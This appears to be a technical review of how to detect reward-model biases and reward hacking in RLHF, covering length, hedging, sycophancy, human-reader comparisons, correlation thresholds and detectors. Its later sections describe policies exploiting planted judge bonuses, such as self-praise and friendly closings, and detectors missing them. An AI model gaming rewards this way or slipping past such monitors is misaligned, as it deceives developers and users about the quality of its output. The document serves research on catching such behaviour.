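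A judge model can handle these cases if its instructions specify which claim matters. For questions with one answer, it could rate how much doubt the response expresses about that answer. A rating of how uncertain the whole response sounds would also count doubt about minor points.

### When hedging is the right answer

Whether an answer should include a hedge depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on how much harm an unflagged mistake would do. Suppose that hedging makes a correct answer worse by d and a wrong answer better by h. If the answer has a probability c of being correct, the average effect of hedging is

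(1 − c) × h − c × d

which is positive when c is below h / (h + d). If needless doubt and an unflagged mistake are equally costly, hedging helps whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. If the mistake is four times as costly, hedging helps up to a probability of 80 per cent. A policy that gets a question right in seven samples out of ten could reasonably answer plainly in a pub quiz but should hedge if the question concerns a drug dose. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that models should adjust how they express certainty to the setting.

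They also tested how people respond to these signals. Participants saw an obscure question about a capital city and the opening of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on plain statements about 90 per cent of the time, as often as on expressions of certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. So when training removes a justified hedge, users are likely to read the remaining plain statement as confident.

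In a longer version of the game, participants saw full answers and learned after each round whether their decision had been right. When wrong answers expressed doubt and correct ones expressed certainty, participants made the right decision 97 per cent of the time. In another group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but expressed certainty. Participants averaged 76 per cent in the early rounds and only 86 per cent in the later ones, although the signals were reliable by then. When five correct answers expressed needless doubt instead, the early average was lower, at 66 per cent, but it rose to 98 per cent in the later rounds.

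Each group had only 25 people, and losing points in a game is a mild penalty. Still, a few confident mistakes had a lasting effect, which is a good reason to weight the correlation more heavily for wrong answers than for correct ones.

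## Legitimate style: comparing reward models with human readers

A correlation between a feature and the reward doesn't show whether the reward model has learned a shortcut or is rewarding good style. Someone who asks how to replace a bicycle chain probably wants numbered steps rather than a solid paragraph, and a reward model that favours the steps is right to do so. Developers can tell the two cases apart by showing human readers the responses that the reward model scored and measuring how much the readers' choices depend on the same feature.

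### Five features and three readers per pair

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models with human readers on length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

The study used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions each expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical technique, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o answered every question, and the double rewrite method of Reber and colleagues turned each answer into a counterfactual pair, with the feature strong in one version and weak in the other. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models, all trained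 on the same 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, scored both versions.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with the stronger feature gets the higher reward

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of readers prefer different versions

Miscalibration here is unrelated to the calibration of stated confidence. Readers also have a skew, which is the share of pairs in which most of them chose the version with the stronger feature.

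Equal skews don't guarantee agreement. If a reward model and the readers each choose the list in 50 of 100 pairs, these could be the same 50, for a miscalibration of 0, or the opposite 50, for a miscalibration of 100 per cent. If their choices are unrelated, and their skews are m and h, the expected miscalibration is

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

This is 50 per cent in the example but only 18 per cent when both skews are 90 per cent. Low miscalibration is therefore less impressive when nearly everyone chooses the same version.

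The table shows the results for the reward models. The fifth column applies the formula above. The last column, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows how often an individual reader disagreed with the majority.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, readers | Miscalibration | Expected if unrelated | Individual reader against majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | about 15% | 19% | 19% |
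| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% | 28% |
| Sycophancy | below readers' | about 50% | 40.6% | 50% | 26% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% | 23% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% | 50–61% | 14% |

(The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration over all five features, 39.4 per cent.)

The reward models and the readers both chose the list nine times out of ten, and on structure the reward models disagreed with the majority less often than an individual reader did. A check of the reward models alone would still flag structure, because it would not show that readers had the same preference.

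Readers chose jargon only about a fifth of the time, while the reward models chose it slightly less than half the time. Jargon therefore looks harmless by the same check. The miscalibration is about what one would expect if the reward models' choices were unrelated to the readers'.

The result for vagueness is similar, although readers agreed with one another more on vagueness than on any other feature. For a question about how researchers had studied the generation of clarification questions, readers preferred an answer with specific technical details, while the model preferred one that listed eight broad headings with hardly anything under each.

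### Correlations on the pairs and in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature between the two versions in a pair with which version was chosen. The average correlation over the five features was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for the readers' choices. For length alone, it was +0.67 for the reward model and −0.09 for the readers.

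To find out where the difference came from, they examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 per cent. These rates correspond to correlations of 0.31 and 0.09 among the pairs that differ in the feature, and including the other pairs would bring both closer to zero. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the correlations in the training data were about the same as the readers' correlations on the rewritten pairs.

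Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify slight patterns in their training data. This explains the results for jargon well, but not those for length. If length and human choice had a correlation of roughly −0.09 in the training data, there was no general preference for long responses that the models could amplify. The reward models may have learned to reward something that usually comes with length, such as structure or detail, or the preference may have come from the language models underlying them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

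### What 100 pairs can establish

After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, between 85 and 98 pairs remained for each feature. With so few pairs, the 26-point gap between the reward models and the readers on length has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the gap on jargon has a similar margin. Both gaps are therefore real, but their sizes are uncertain, and a gap of 10 points could not have been distinguished from zero. Shrinking the margin to 5 points would take about 700 pairs. Using four reward models doesn't narrow it much, because all four scored the same pairs.

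The readers' agreement rate is another reason for caution. It counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds, so three people tossing coins would score 75 per cent. The readers scored 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy. They evidently had little consistent opinion about which of two such versions was better, so even an excellent reward model couldn't have matched their majority reliably. The skew for length is still informative, because over the whole set the readers chose the shorter version about twice as often as the longer one.

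It also matters who the readers were. Crowd-workers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, and they had the necessary expertise but also knew the hypothesis. For jargon, GPT-4o was instructed to write for a technically proficient audience, but members of the public judged the result, and engineers might have accepted more of the jargon.

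The pairs also exaggerate each feature on purpose. GPT-4o was told to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which is close to asking for padding. Readers' dislike of the result doesn't show that they dislike long answers in general.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on examples that mark the version with the exaggerated feature as worse. Miscalibration fell by 22.7 percentage points on vagueness (95 per cent confidence interval 9.4 to 36.0) and by 17.0 on jargon (2.9 to 31.1). It rose by 4.7 points on structure and 3.8 on sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than readers did. Training against a preference that readers share would be expected to raise miscalibration, but the confidence intervals for both increases include zero.

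### Removing the dependence on length

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct example of overcorrection. It argues that how much length should count depends on the question, and that a correction that ignores this will damage the reward model.

They trained four reward models on the WebGPT comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The first was ordinary. For the second, they balanced the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The third used ODIN, a method that learns separate scores for length and quality and then discards the length score. The fourth used their own method, ALBM, which keeps both scores but lets the prompt decide how much length counts:

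reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

An error in the table means that the reward model scored the rejected answer above the one people had chosen.

| Reward model | Correlation of length and reward | Errors, people chose the longer answer | Errors, people chose the shorter answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
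| ODIN | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Balancing the data and using ODIN each removed the positive correlation, but each also more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs length-sensitive and interpret the extra errors as damage to a legitimate preference. But the label means only that the chosen answer was longer, and people may have chosen it because it was correct.

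In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with their own correction but interpreted it the opposite way. A reward model that ranked answers by length alone would be right on every pair where people chose the longer answer and wrong on all the rest. Losing some accuracy on the first group may therefore mean only that the reward model has stopped using length as a shortcut.

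The results from Bu and colleagues mostly support this reading. When the two groups of pairs are weighted equally, the average error rate is 41.8 per cent for the ordinary reward model, 40.8 per cent with balanced data and 42.1 per cent with ODIN. The corrected models were about as good as the ordinary one at telling better answers from worse ones. Their overall accuracy fell because they no longer benefited from the fact that longer answers win more often than they lose in WebGPT.

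ALBM provides better evidence that length matters more for some prompts than for others. Its average error rate is 38.5 per cent, lower than the other three, so letting the prompt set the weight seems to have added information. The gain is only about 2 to 4 points, though, and with two other starting models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model.

The policies trained on these rewards differed more clearly. Responses averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward, 228 with ALBM and 125 with balanced data, compared with 198 before training. GPT-4o compared the ALBM and balanced-data policies' responses with those of the ordinary-reward policy. The ALBM policy won 37 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent, while the balanced-data policy won 25 per cent and lost 45 per cent. GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, which would put the balanced-data policy at a disadvantage.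 That preference can't explain why the ALBM policy beat the ordinary-reward policy, because the ALBM policy's responses were shorter on average.

### A rule for flagging

These results suggest that flagging a gap between the reward model and informed readers would work better than flagging a large correlation. For each type of task, both rate the same responses, and the gap is the difference in how strongly their ratings depend on the feature. Informed readers are people who know enough about the subject to notice errors and padding.

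The WebGPT results illustrate this comparison on ordinary responses, without any rewriting. People chose the longer answer in about 56 per cent of pairs. From the error rates above, the ordinary reward model chose it in about 73 per cent, the two corrected models in 48 per cent and ALBM in 59 per cent, which are differences of +17, −8 and +3 points from the human rate. The ordinary reward model should be flagged. The corrected models and ALBM all have correlations close to zero, but the corrected models now lean slightly towards shorter answers, while ALBM mildly favours longer ones, much as the readers did.

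Splitting the comparison by type of task matters because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose readers choose the longer answer 80 per cent of the time when they want an explanation and 20 per cent of the time when they want a quick fact, while a reward model chooses it 50 per cent of the time on both. The average gap is zero, although the reward model is off by 30 percentage points on each type.

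There is some evidence that real readers vary in this way. Bu and colleagues found that the correlation between human ratings and length differed across discussion forums on academic life, cooking, baking and legal advice. The annotation guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human comparisons, defines verbosity relative to the prompt, so two responses of the same length can receive different verbosity ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" counts as succinct, and the same answer with a restatement and an explanation counts as verbose.

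The human figure also has to come from the same responses, because it varies widely between sets. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared formatted and plain versions of 30 answers and chose the formatted one 57 per cent of the time. The figure for structure in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues was about 90 per cent. The human data in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) show hardly any preference for length, with chosen responses averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Sentiment and politeness also had little influence in that data.

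*Judging the Judges* defines bias much as the rule does, as a systematic preference that human readers don't share. Four of the five language models it tested as judges chose the formatted version almost every time, while GPT-4o's choices were close to the annotators'. But there were only 60 human verdicts, so the true rate at which people choose the formatted version could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 70 per cent.

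Counting choices can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose that in every pair, 60 per cent of readers prefer the list. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an ideal reward model gives the list a lead of about 0.4 each time, so the list always has the higher reward and the skew is 100 per cent. The reward model would seem to overvalue lists by 40 points even though its scores match the readers' preferences exactly. Converting each lead into a probability and averaging the probabilities gives 60 per cent, the same as the readers. This effect could explain some of the gap for the four judges in *Judging the Judges*. It can't explain the results for jargon or padding, because readers mostly rejected both, and an ideal reward model would have chosen them even less often than the readers did.

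Finally, the responses must include pairs in which readers preferred the one with more of a given feature, such as length, and pairs in which they preferred the one with less. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a test set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the shorter one. This is a good way to catch a reward model that favors longer responses. However, a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score, so the test also needs a matching set in which voters preferred the longer one.

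### When readers share the bias

Using readers as the standard has an obvious weakness, which is that they may be taken in by the same things as the reward model. The earlier split of reward into quality and error, r = q + e, shows the consequence. Readers' judgements have their own error u, so what they report is q + u. If both are on the same scale, the gap for a feature g is

Cov(g, r) − Cov(g, q + u) = Cov(g, e) − Cov(g, u)

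The legitimate part, Cov(g, q), cancels, as intended. But a bias that readers and the reward model share to the same degree also cancels, so the gap is zero however harmful that bias is.

Confident wording is a likely example, since crowd-workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more errors in assertive responses. A reward model trained on such readers' choices would probably share their bias, so comparing the model with them would not reveal it.

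The rule does no better with sycophancy. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, readers chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, so the reward models would pass. (The language models tested as judges would fail, since they chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time.) But when Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, later Skywork reward models sided with wrong users on a sizeable share of them. The pairs in the Bharadwaj study measure how far a response validates an opinion, and can't show whether a reward model would endorse a false one. The readers in that study were also judging flattery aimed at someone else.

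Questions with known answers are a safer standard than readers' choices for judging agreement and hedging. Comparison with readers is more useful for length, structure and tone, where much of a response's quality depends on whether readers find it clear or pleasant.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examines responses to descriptions of medical cases. The responses that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losing ones, and a stronger record in these comparisons was associated with worse results on the criteria that matter most for safety. Because the stakes are high in medical questions, reward models should be compared with clinicians' ratings of specific risks as well as with an overall preference.

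Researchers can also test whether readers are following length or quality. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, and annotators chose the better one 66.9 per cent of the time. Those choices can't show which property the annotators were responding to. *JudgmentBench* therefore generated new versions of the weaker outputs that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the annotators made 300 more judgements. An annotator who now switches to the weaker output is probably following length. The test is imperfect because a regenerated output may also differ in quality from the one it replaces, but it requires little enough work to run before treating a group of readers as the standard.

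### Differences between readers and between languages

An average over readers can hide disagreement among them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies 1,396 people in 35 countries who rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Each person rated up to four responses to the same prompt, so the researchers could compare responses within prompts, as the check does.

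People differed consistently in how much weight they gave to length. Those whose written comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A reward model could therefore match the average reader while favoring answers that are too long for some people and too short for others.

However, these differences mattered little for predicting choices. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved it by 1.11 points. One reason is that people had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate their individual weights well. It therefore makes sense to start with a group average for each type of task.

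Chen, Zheng and Zhu also found that asking people what they value can miss features related to their ratings. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the opening survey didn't cover, were at least as closely related to the ratings as text measures of the qualities it did cover, such as factuality and creativity. Comparisons with reward models should therefore use readers' choices between actual responses.

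Hedging may also mean different things in different languages. If writers in one language routinely soften their claims out of politeness, a phrase that translates as "perhaps" may express less doubt than it does in English. A single standard for hedging would then flag ordinary politeness. The same could happen with length or warmth, or between groups who write the same language differently. The evidence above doesn't show how large these differences are. For example, the crowd-workers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues judged only English text.

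Replacing the missing readers with a language model is risky. In *BabelJudge* (2026), the same procedure for padding answers fooled a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B significantly more often in Hindi than in English. In Swahili, the judge's verdicts were consistent only 48 per cent of the time when the two answers were swapped. If developers used this judge in place of Hindi readers, a reward model that overvalued padding in Hindi could appear to match those readers' preferences. When there is no data on readers' choices in a language, a correlation measured in that language justifies collecting the data but does not yet justify correcting the reward model.

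## Choosing a threshold: a 0.7 cut-off applied to published results

Anyone who runs the check has to decide how large a correlation calls for a closer look. One online RLHF tutorial includes a short Python function that computes the Pearson correlation between word count and reward across a batch of responses and returns a warning if it is above 0.7. The tutorial presents the function as a simple example and gives no reason for choosing 0.7, so the number is one author's default, not a standard.

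### What 0.7 would have caught

Fein and colleagues computed the pooled Spearman correlation between length and reward on RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred response and at least one rejected response. The table lists these correlations alongside results from the controlled test on school mathematics problems. "Effect of verbosity" is the percentage-point change in how often the correct solution wins when it is verbose instead of concise. The last two columns give both measurements after the researchers removed the direction associated with length from each reward model.

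| Reward model | Correlation | Effect of verbosity | Correlation, corrected | Effect of verbosity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.611 | +34.2 | 0.067 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 | −11.8 | 0.496 | −3.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −25.0 | 0.441 | −6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 | −13.9 | 0.305 | −3.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 | −7.5 | 0.305 | −5.5 |

A cut-off of 0.7 flags none of the five reward models, although the controlled test found a length bias in every one. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would flag them all, but it would suggest the wrong bias for four of them. Those four have positive correlations between reward and length on RewardBench2, which suggests that they favour longer responses, but they penalise verbose solutions in the controlled test.

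The corrected columns show a more serious problem with the cut-off. The correction reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's penalty on verbose solutions from 25 points to about 6, but the model's pooled correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. A developer who watched only the correlation would conclude that the correction had made the reward model worse. No threshold can fix this, because the pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts and differences in quality between responses.

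The tutorial's function uses Pearson correlation, while these figures are Spearman correlations. If length and reward followed a joint normal distribution, DeBERTa's 0.611 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.63, still below the 0.7 cut-off. But response lengths are usually skewed, and a few very long responses can change a Pearson correlation considerably, so a threshold chosen for one coefficient may not suit the other.

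The function does little better on within-prompt correlations. Of the three ordinary reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained, it would flag only the one for WebGPT. It would miss the one for RLCD, where length also accounted for most of the gain in reward. The function also never flags negative correlations, however large.

### Sampling error

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the true value. The usual way to put an interval around it is Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that the error has nearly the same size everywhere:

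z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.2 from 100 independent responses, z is 0.203 and its standard error is 0.102. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.00 to 0.38. The data are consistent with almost no relation and with one nearly twice as strong as the estimate. Narrowing the interval to within 0.05 of the estimate on either side would take about 1,400 responses.

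In very small samples, a correlation can exceed 0.7 by chance. If length and reward are unrelated, eight responses to one prompt will give a correlation above 0.7 about one time in 40. Someone who applied the tutorial's function separately to 200 such prompts should expect about five warnings, even if the reward model had no length bias.

Responses that share a prompt are not independent. In an extreme case, if 100 responses were ten near-copies for each of ten prompts, they would carry about as much information as ten responses, and the interval around a pooled correlation of 0.2 would run from −0.49 to 0.74.

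The remedy is to resample by prompt. Each resample draws prompts at random with replacement, as many as in the original set, and includes all the responses to each prompt drawn. The average within-prompt correlation is computed for each resample, and after a thousand or more resamples, the middle 95 per cent of these averages gives the interval. A quick approximation is the original average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the within-prompt correlations divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

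For a fixed total number of responses, more prompts are usually better than more responses per prompt. The table assumes the true correlation averages about zero and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 800 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | 64 | 6,400 | ±0.06 |
| 800 | 8 | 6,400 | ±0.03 |

Extra responses make the correlation for each prompt more precise, but they don't reveal how the reward model treats other prompts.

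### Repeated testing

Suppose a developer tests four features at each of 50 checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved at different points in training. At the 5 per cent significance level, about ten of these 200 tests will raise an alarm even if none of the features is related to reward.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. With 100 independent responses per test, this raises the smallest correlation that counts as significant from 0.20 to about 0.36. It also makes each test less sensitive, so a true correlation of 0.3 would be detected only about a quarter of the time.

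Another option is to require alarms at two successive checkpoints. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to about 0.5. But the errors won't be independent if every checkpoint uses the same prompts, because a peculiarity of those prompts can produce the same false alarm each time. Confirming an alarm on new prompts is therefore safer.

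Some monitoring software tests far more often than this. *Reward hacking proxy*, a documentation page for the training monitor rlwatch, describes two alarms. The first warns when the variance of the rewards exceeds three times a baseline taken from the first 20 steps after warm-up. The second tests at every step whether the rewards form two clusters, which might be normal and hacked responses, and by default warns when the p-value is below 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the second could give up to about 50 false alarms. The documentation suggests a limit of 0.01 or 0.001 for stricter detection.

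### Noisy measurement

Errors in measuring a feature usually shrink its correlation with reward. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between responses, with random error making up the rest. If the reward itself is exact,

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.5 therefore appears as 0.4 if the reliability is 0.64.

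One way to estimate reliability is to measure the same responses twice, with two judge models or two human labellers. If their errors are unrelated and of similar size, the correlation between the two sets of measurements is the reliability. A reward model gives a response the same score each time, but an LLM judge that samples its answers may not. If the scores vary, the formula must include a second factor for the reliability of the reward.

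A single cut-off for all four features is therefore much stricter for some than for others. Token counts have almost no measurement error, so length reaches a cut-off of 0.7 when its true correlation with reward is about 0.7. If a hedging classifier has a reliability of 0.64, the true correlation must be 0.875 to reach the same cut-off. At a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect correlation would only just reach the cut-off.

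The formula corrects only for random errors. If a sentiment classifier scores formatted lists as cheerful, and the reward model gives lists higher rewards, the error will inflate the correlation between sentiment and reward. Dividing by the square root of the reliability would then make a false result look stronger.

### Narrowed range

A correlation also depends on how much the feature varies. For example, if a starting model's responses to a given prompt have a standard deviation of 80 tokens in length and 1 in reward, and the two have a correlation of 0.6, the reward rises by an average of 0.0075 for each extra token.

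Training makes the responses uniformly long, and the standard deviation of length falls to 20 tokens, a quarter of what it was. The reward model is the same and still adds 0.0075 per token. If the variation in reward from other causes is also the same, the new correlation is

(0.25 × 0.6) / √(1 − 0.6² + 0.25² × 0.6²) ≈ 0.18

The correlation between reward and length has nearly disappeared, even though the hack has succeeded. A developer who first ran the check at the end of training could easily conclude that length had never been a problem. The variance alarm in rlwatch has a similar weakness, because the variance can fall again once nearly every response exploits the same fault.

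Two other measurements help here. The slope, the extra reward per extra token, doesn't shrink in this example. The average length shows the change directly if someone recorded it before training began.

Yes-or-no features have the same problem when they are rare or nearly universal. Suppose that agreeing responses score one within-group standard deviation higher than the others. The correlation is 0.45 when half the responses agree but only 0.21 when 5 per cent do, even though the reward for agreeing is the same.

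### Thresholds in tokens

A threshold makes more sense in units that a user would notice, such as tokens or percentage points. The covariance identity from the opening section provides the conversion, because covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. For length near the start of training,

change in mean length ≈ t × correlation × SD of length × SD of reward

where t is again the strength of optimisation and SD stands for standard deviation, both within a prompt.

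Best-of-N gives an even simpler version. If rewards are roughly normal, the best of eight responses scores on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If length also rises with reward in a straight line, the selected response is longer than average by

1.42 × correlation × SD of length

Here is what this gives for two invented sets of prompts:

| Prompts | Correlation | SD of length | Extra length from best-of-8 |
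|---|---|---|---|
| One-line factual answers | 0.7 | 5 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Long explanations | 0.1 | 150 tokens | 21 tokens |

The weaker correlation causes about four times as much change. To set a threshold, the developer chooses the smallest change that matters and calculates the correlation that would produce it. If that change is 20 tokens and the standard deviation of length is 80 tokens, the limit is 20 / (1.42 × 80), or about 0.18. The factual answers need no limit, because even a correlation of 1 would add only 7 tokens.

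For reinforcement learning, most developers log the KL divergence from the starting model. If reward and length follow a joint normal distribution, the ideal solution of the training objective has a KL divergence of ½ × (t × SD of reward)². Substituting this into the formula for length gives

change in mean length = correlation × SD of length × √(2 × KL)

With a KL divergence of 2 and a standard deviation of 80 tokens, a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 32 extra tokens. Keeping the change within 20 tokens requires a correlation of no more than 0.125. These figures are rough because rewards are seldom exactly normal and the formula has the same limits as the covariance identity.

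By the same arithmetic, agreement needs a much lower threshold than length. Suppose the starting model agrees with 30 per cent of users who are wrong. The standard deviation of the yes-or-no label is √(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.46, so with a correlation of only 0.1, best-of-8 would raise the rate by about 6.5 percentage points. A developer who would tolerate a rise of 2 points has to set the threshold near 0.03. Distinguishing 0.03 from zero takes roughly 4,300 independent responses, so a small batch can't show that a reward model's correlation with agreement is below the threshold.

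### Biases planted in a judge

Arithmetic can suggest a threshold, but testing one requires cases where somebody knows that hacking occurred and when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such cases by planting biases in a reward. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two LLM judges. One scores each response against a rubric, and the other checks for a single planted feature and returns 1 if it is present. The policy trains on

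reward = rubric score + 0.5 × planted feature

The researchers can see the rubric and bonus parts of the reward at every step, so they know which one caused a rise. They planted four features: particular words, a rigid three-part format, a friendly or reassuring closing phrase, and praise of the response within the response. None of these is length, agreement or hedging, though the friendly closing is close to positive sentiment.

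They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each bonus on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking using two signals, each smoothed over five steps. One is the average difference between the full reward and the rubric score. The other is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the planted feature. They placed the start at the first step where both signals reach their thresholds. Since any choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations, with differences of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and shares of 15, 20, 25 or 30 per cent, and used the most common starting step as the reference.

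| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Reference step | Range over 12 threshold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |

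The choice of threshold moved the date by fewer than 15 steps in four of the runs, but by 142 steps for the three-part format. That format was hard for the policy to produce, and its use took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The exact threshold therefore matters mainly when a hack spreads gradually rather than suddenly.

The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds of finding the planted feature in successful responses divided by the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios took hold earlier. There are only three runs per dataset, but the pattern suggests that a policy may first learn to exploit features that initially accompany good responses and so look like legitimate style.

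These runs also show that a fixed correlation threshold can be badly suited to detecting a rare feature. Suppose the rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and are unrelated to the planted feature. If the feature appears in one response out of a thousand, its correlation with the full reward is only about 0.05, even though its bonus is larger than the standard deviation of the rubric scores. The correlation is highest, at 0.64, when half the responses contain the feature, so a cut-off of 0.7 would miss this bonus at every stage of training.

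Wang and colleagues then tested several detectors on the six runs with hacking. The detectors could see the responses and the overall reward, but not its two parts. The simplest was a language model that read three responses, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and showing it the reward didn't help. The best was an agent that could choose which steps to inspect, count phrases and run its own analyses. It detected hacking in all six runs and dated the hacking with an average error of 20 steps.

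One of the other agents, Claude Code running Haiku, dated the self-praise hack on HealthBench 302 steps too early and attributed it to growing length. Length often changes during training, so it can distract from the feature the reward actually favours. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so it can't show how often the detectors would flag a run without hacking.

### Evaluator Stress Tests

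False alarms do have a measured rate in Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Their method rewrites a response and watches how its score changes. Five rewrites change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and preserve the content. Five others change the content and preserve the format. The test statistic is the share of the total change that comes from format:

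G = drop from changing format / (drop from changing format + drop from changing content)

A response whose score falls by 0.3 when its format changes and by 0.1 when its content changes has G = 0.75, ignoring the tiny constant that the formula adds to the denominator. The method flags responses with G above a threshold. Akter and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6 because this gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms on responses that people had labelled.

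G is reliable only when both drops are positive. In one of the paper's examples of format exploitation, the drops are 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content, so G is 1.6, even though the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1. With drops of 0.10 and −0.15, G would be −2 and the response would not be flagged, although its format raised its score and its content did not. Separate thresholds for the two drops would be safer.

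For the main language-model test, the researchers trained versions of Llama-3 on four tasks, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. About 17 per cent showed gaming, meaning the response exploited the judge. The full detector combined G with two other signals, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings during training.

According to the abstract, 74.2 per cent of the detector's flags were correct and it found 78.6 per cent of the gaming. These are also the figures for the most favourable of the eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the full detector are 71.7 and 75.2 per cent, close to the average of the eight combinations. These lower figures are also more consistent with the reported false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent of honest responses.

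How much that rate matters depends on how common gaming is. The table applies the lower detection figure, 75.2 per cent, to 1,000 responses.

| Share of responses with gaming | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1%, as in the study | 129 | 51 | 71% |
| 1% | 8 | 61 | 11% |

If only 1 per cent of responses were hacks, reviewers would spend nearly all their time on honest ones. A threshold that works well on a test set with many hacks may therefore be too loose early in training, when hacks are still rare.

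The quality of the rewrites also matters. Software checked whether each rewrite preserved the original meaning. Stricter checks halved the false-alarm rate to 3.1 per cent, but detection fell to 71.3 per cent. Where format rewrites failed the checks, the false-alarm rate was 18.3 per cent. Any threshold for counterfactual pairs likewise depends on how well the pairs isolate one feature.

Akter and colleagues also tried a detector that used only length. It scored 0.534, compared with 0.734 for the full detector. They report both numbers as F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of gaming found, but also as areas under a curve. Length alone was moderately useful if these are F1 scores, since flagging everything would score about 0.29, but almost useless if they are areas under a curve, since random guessing would score 0.5.

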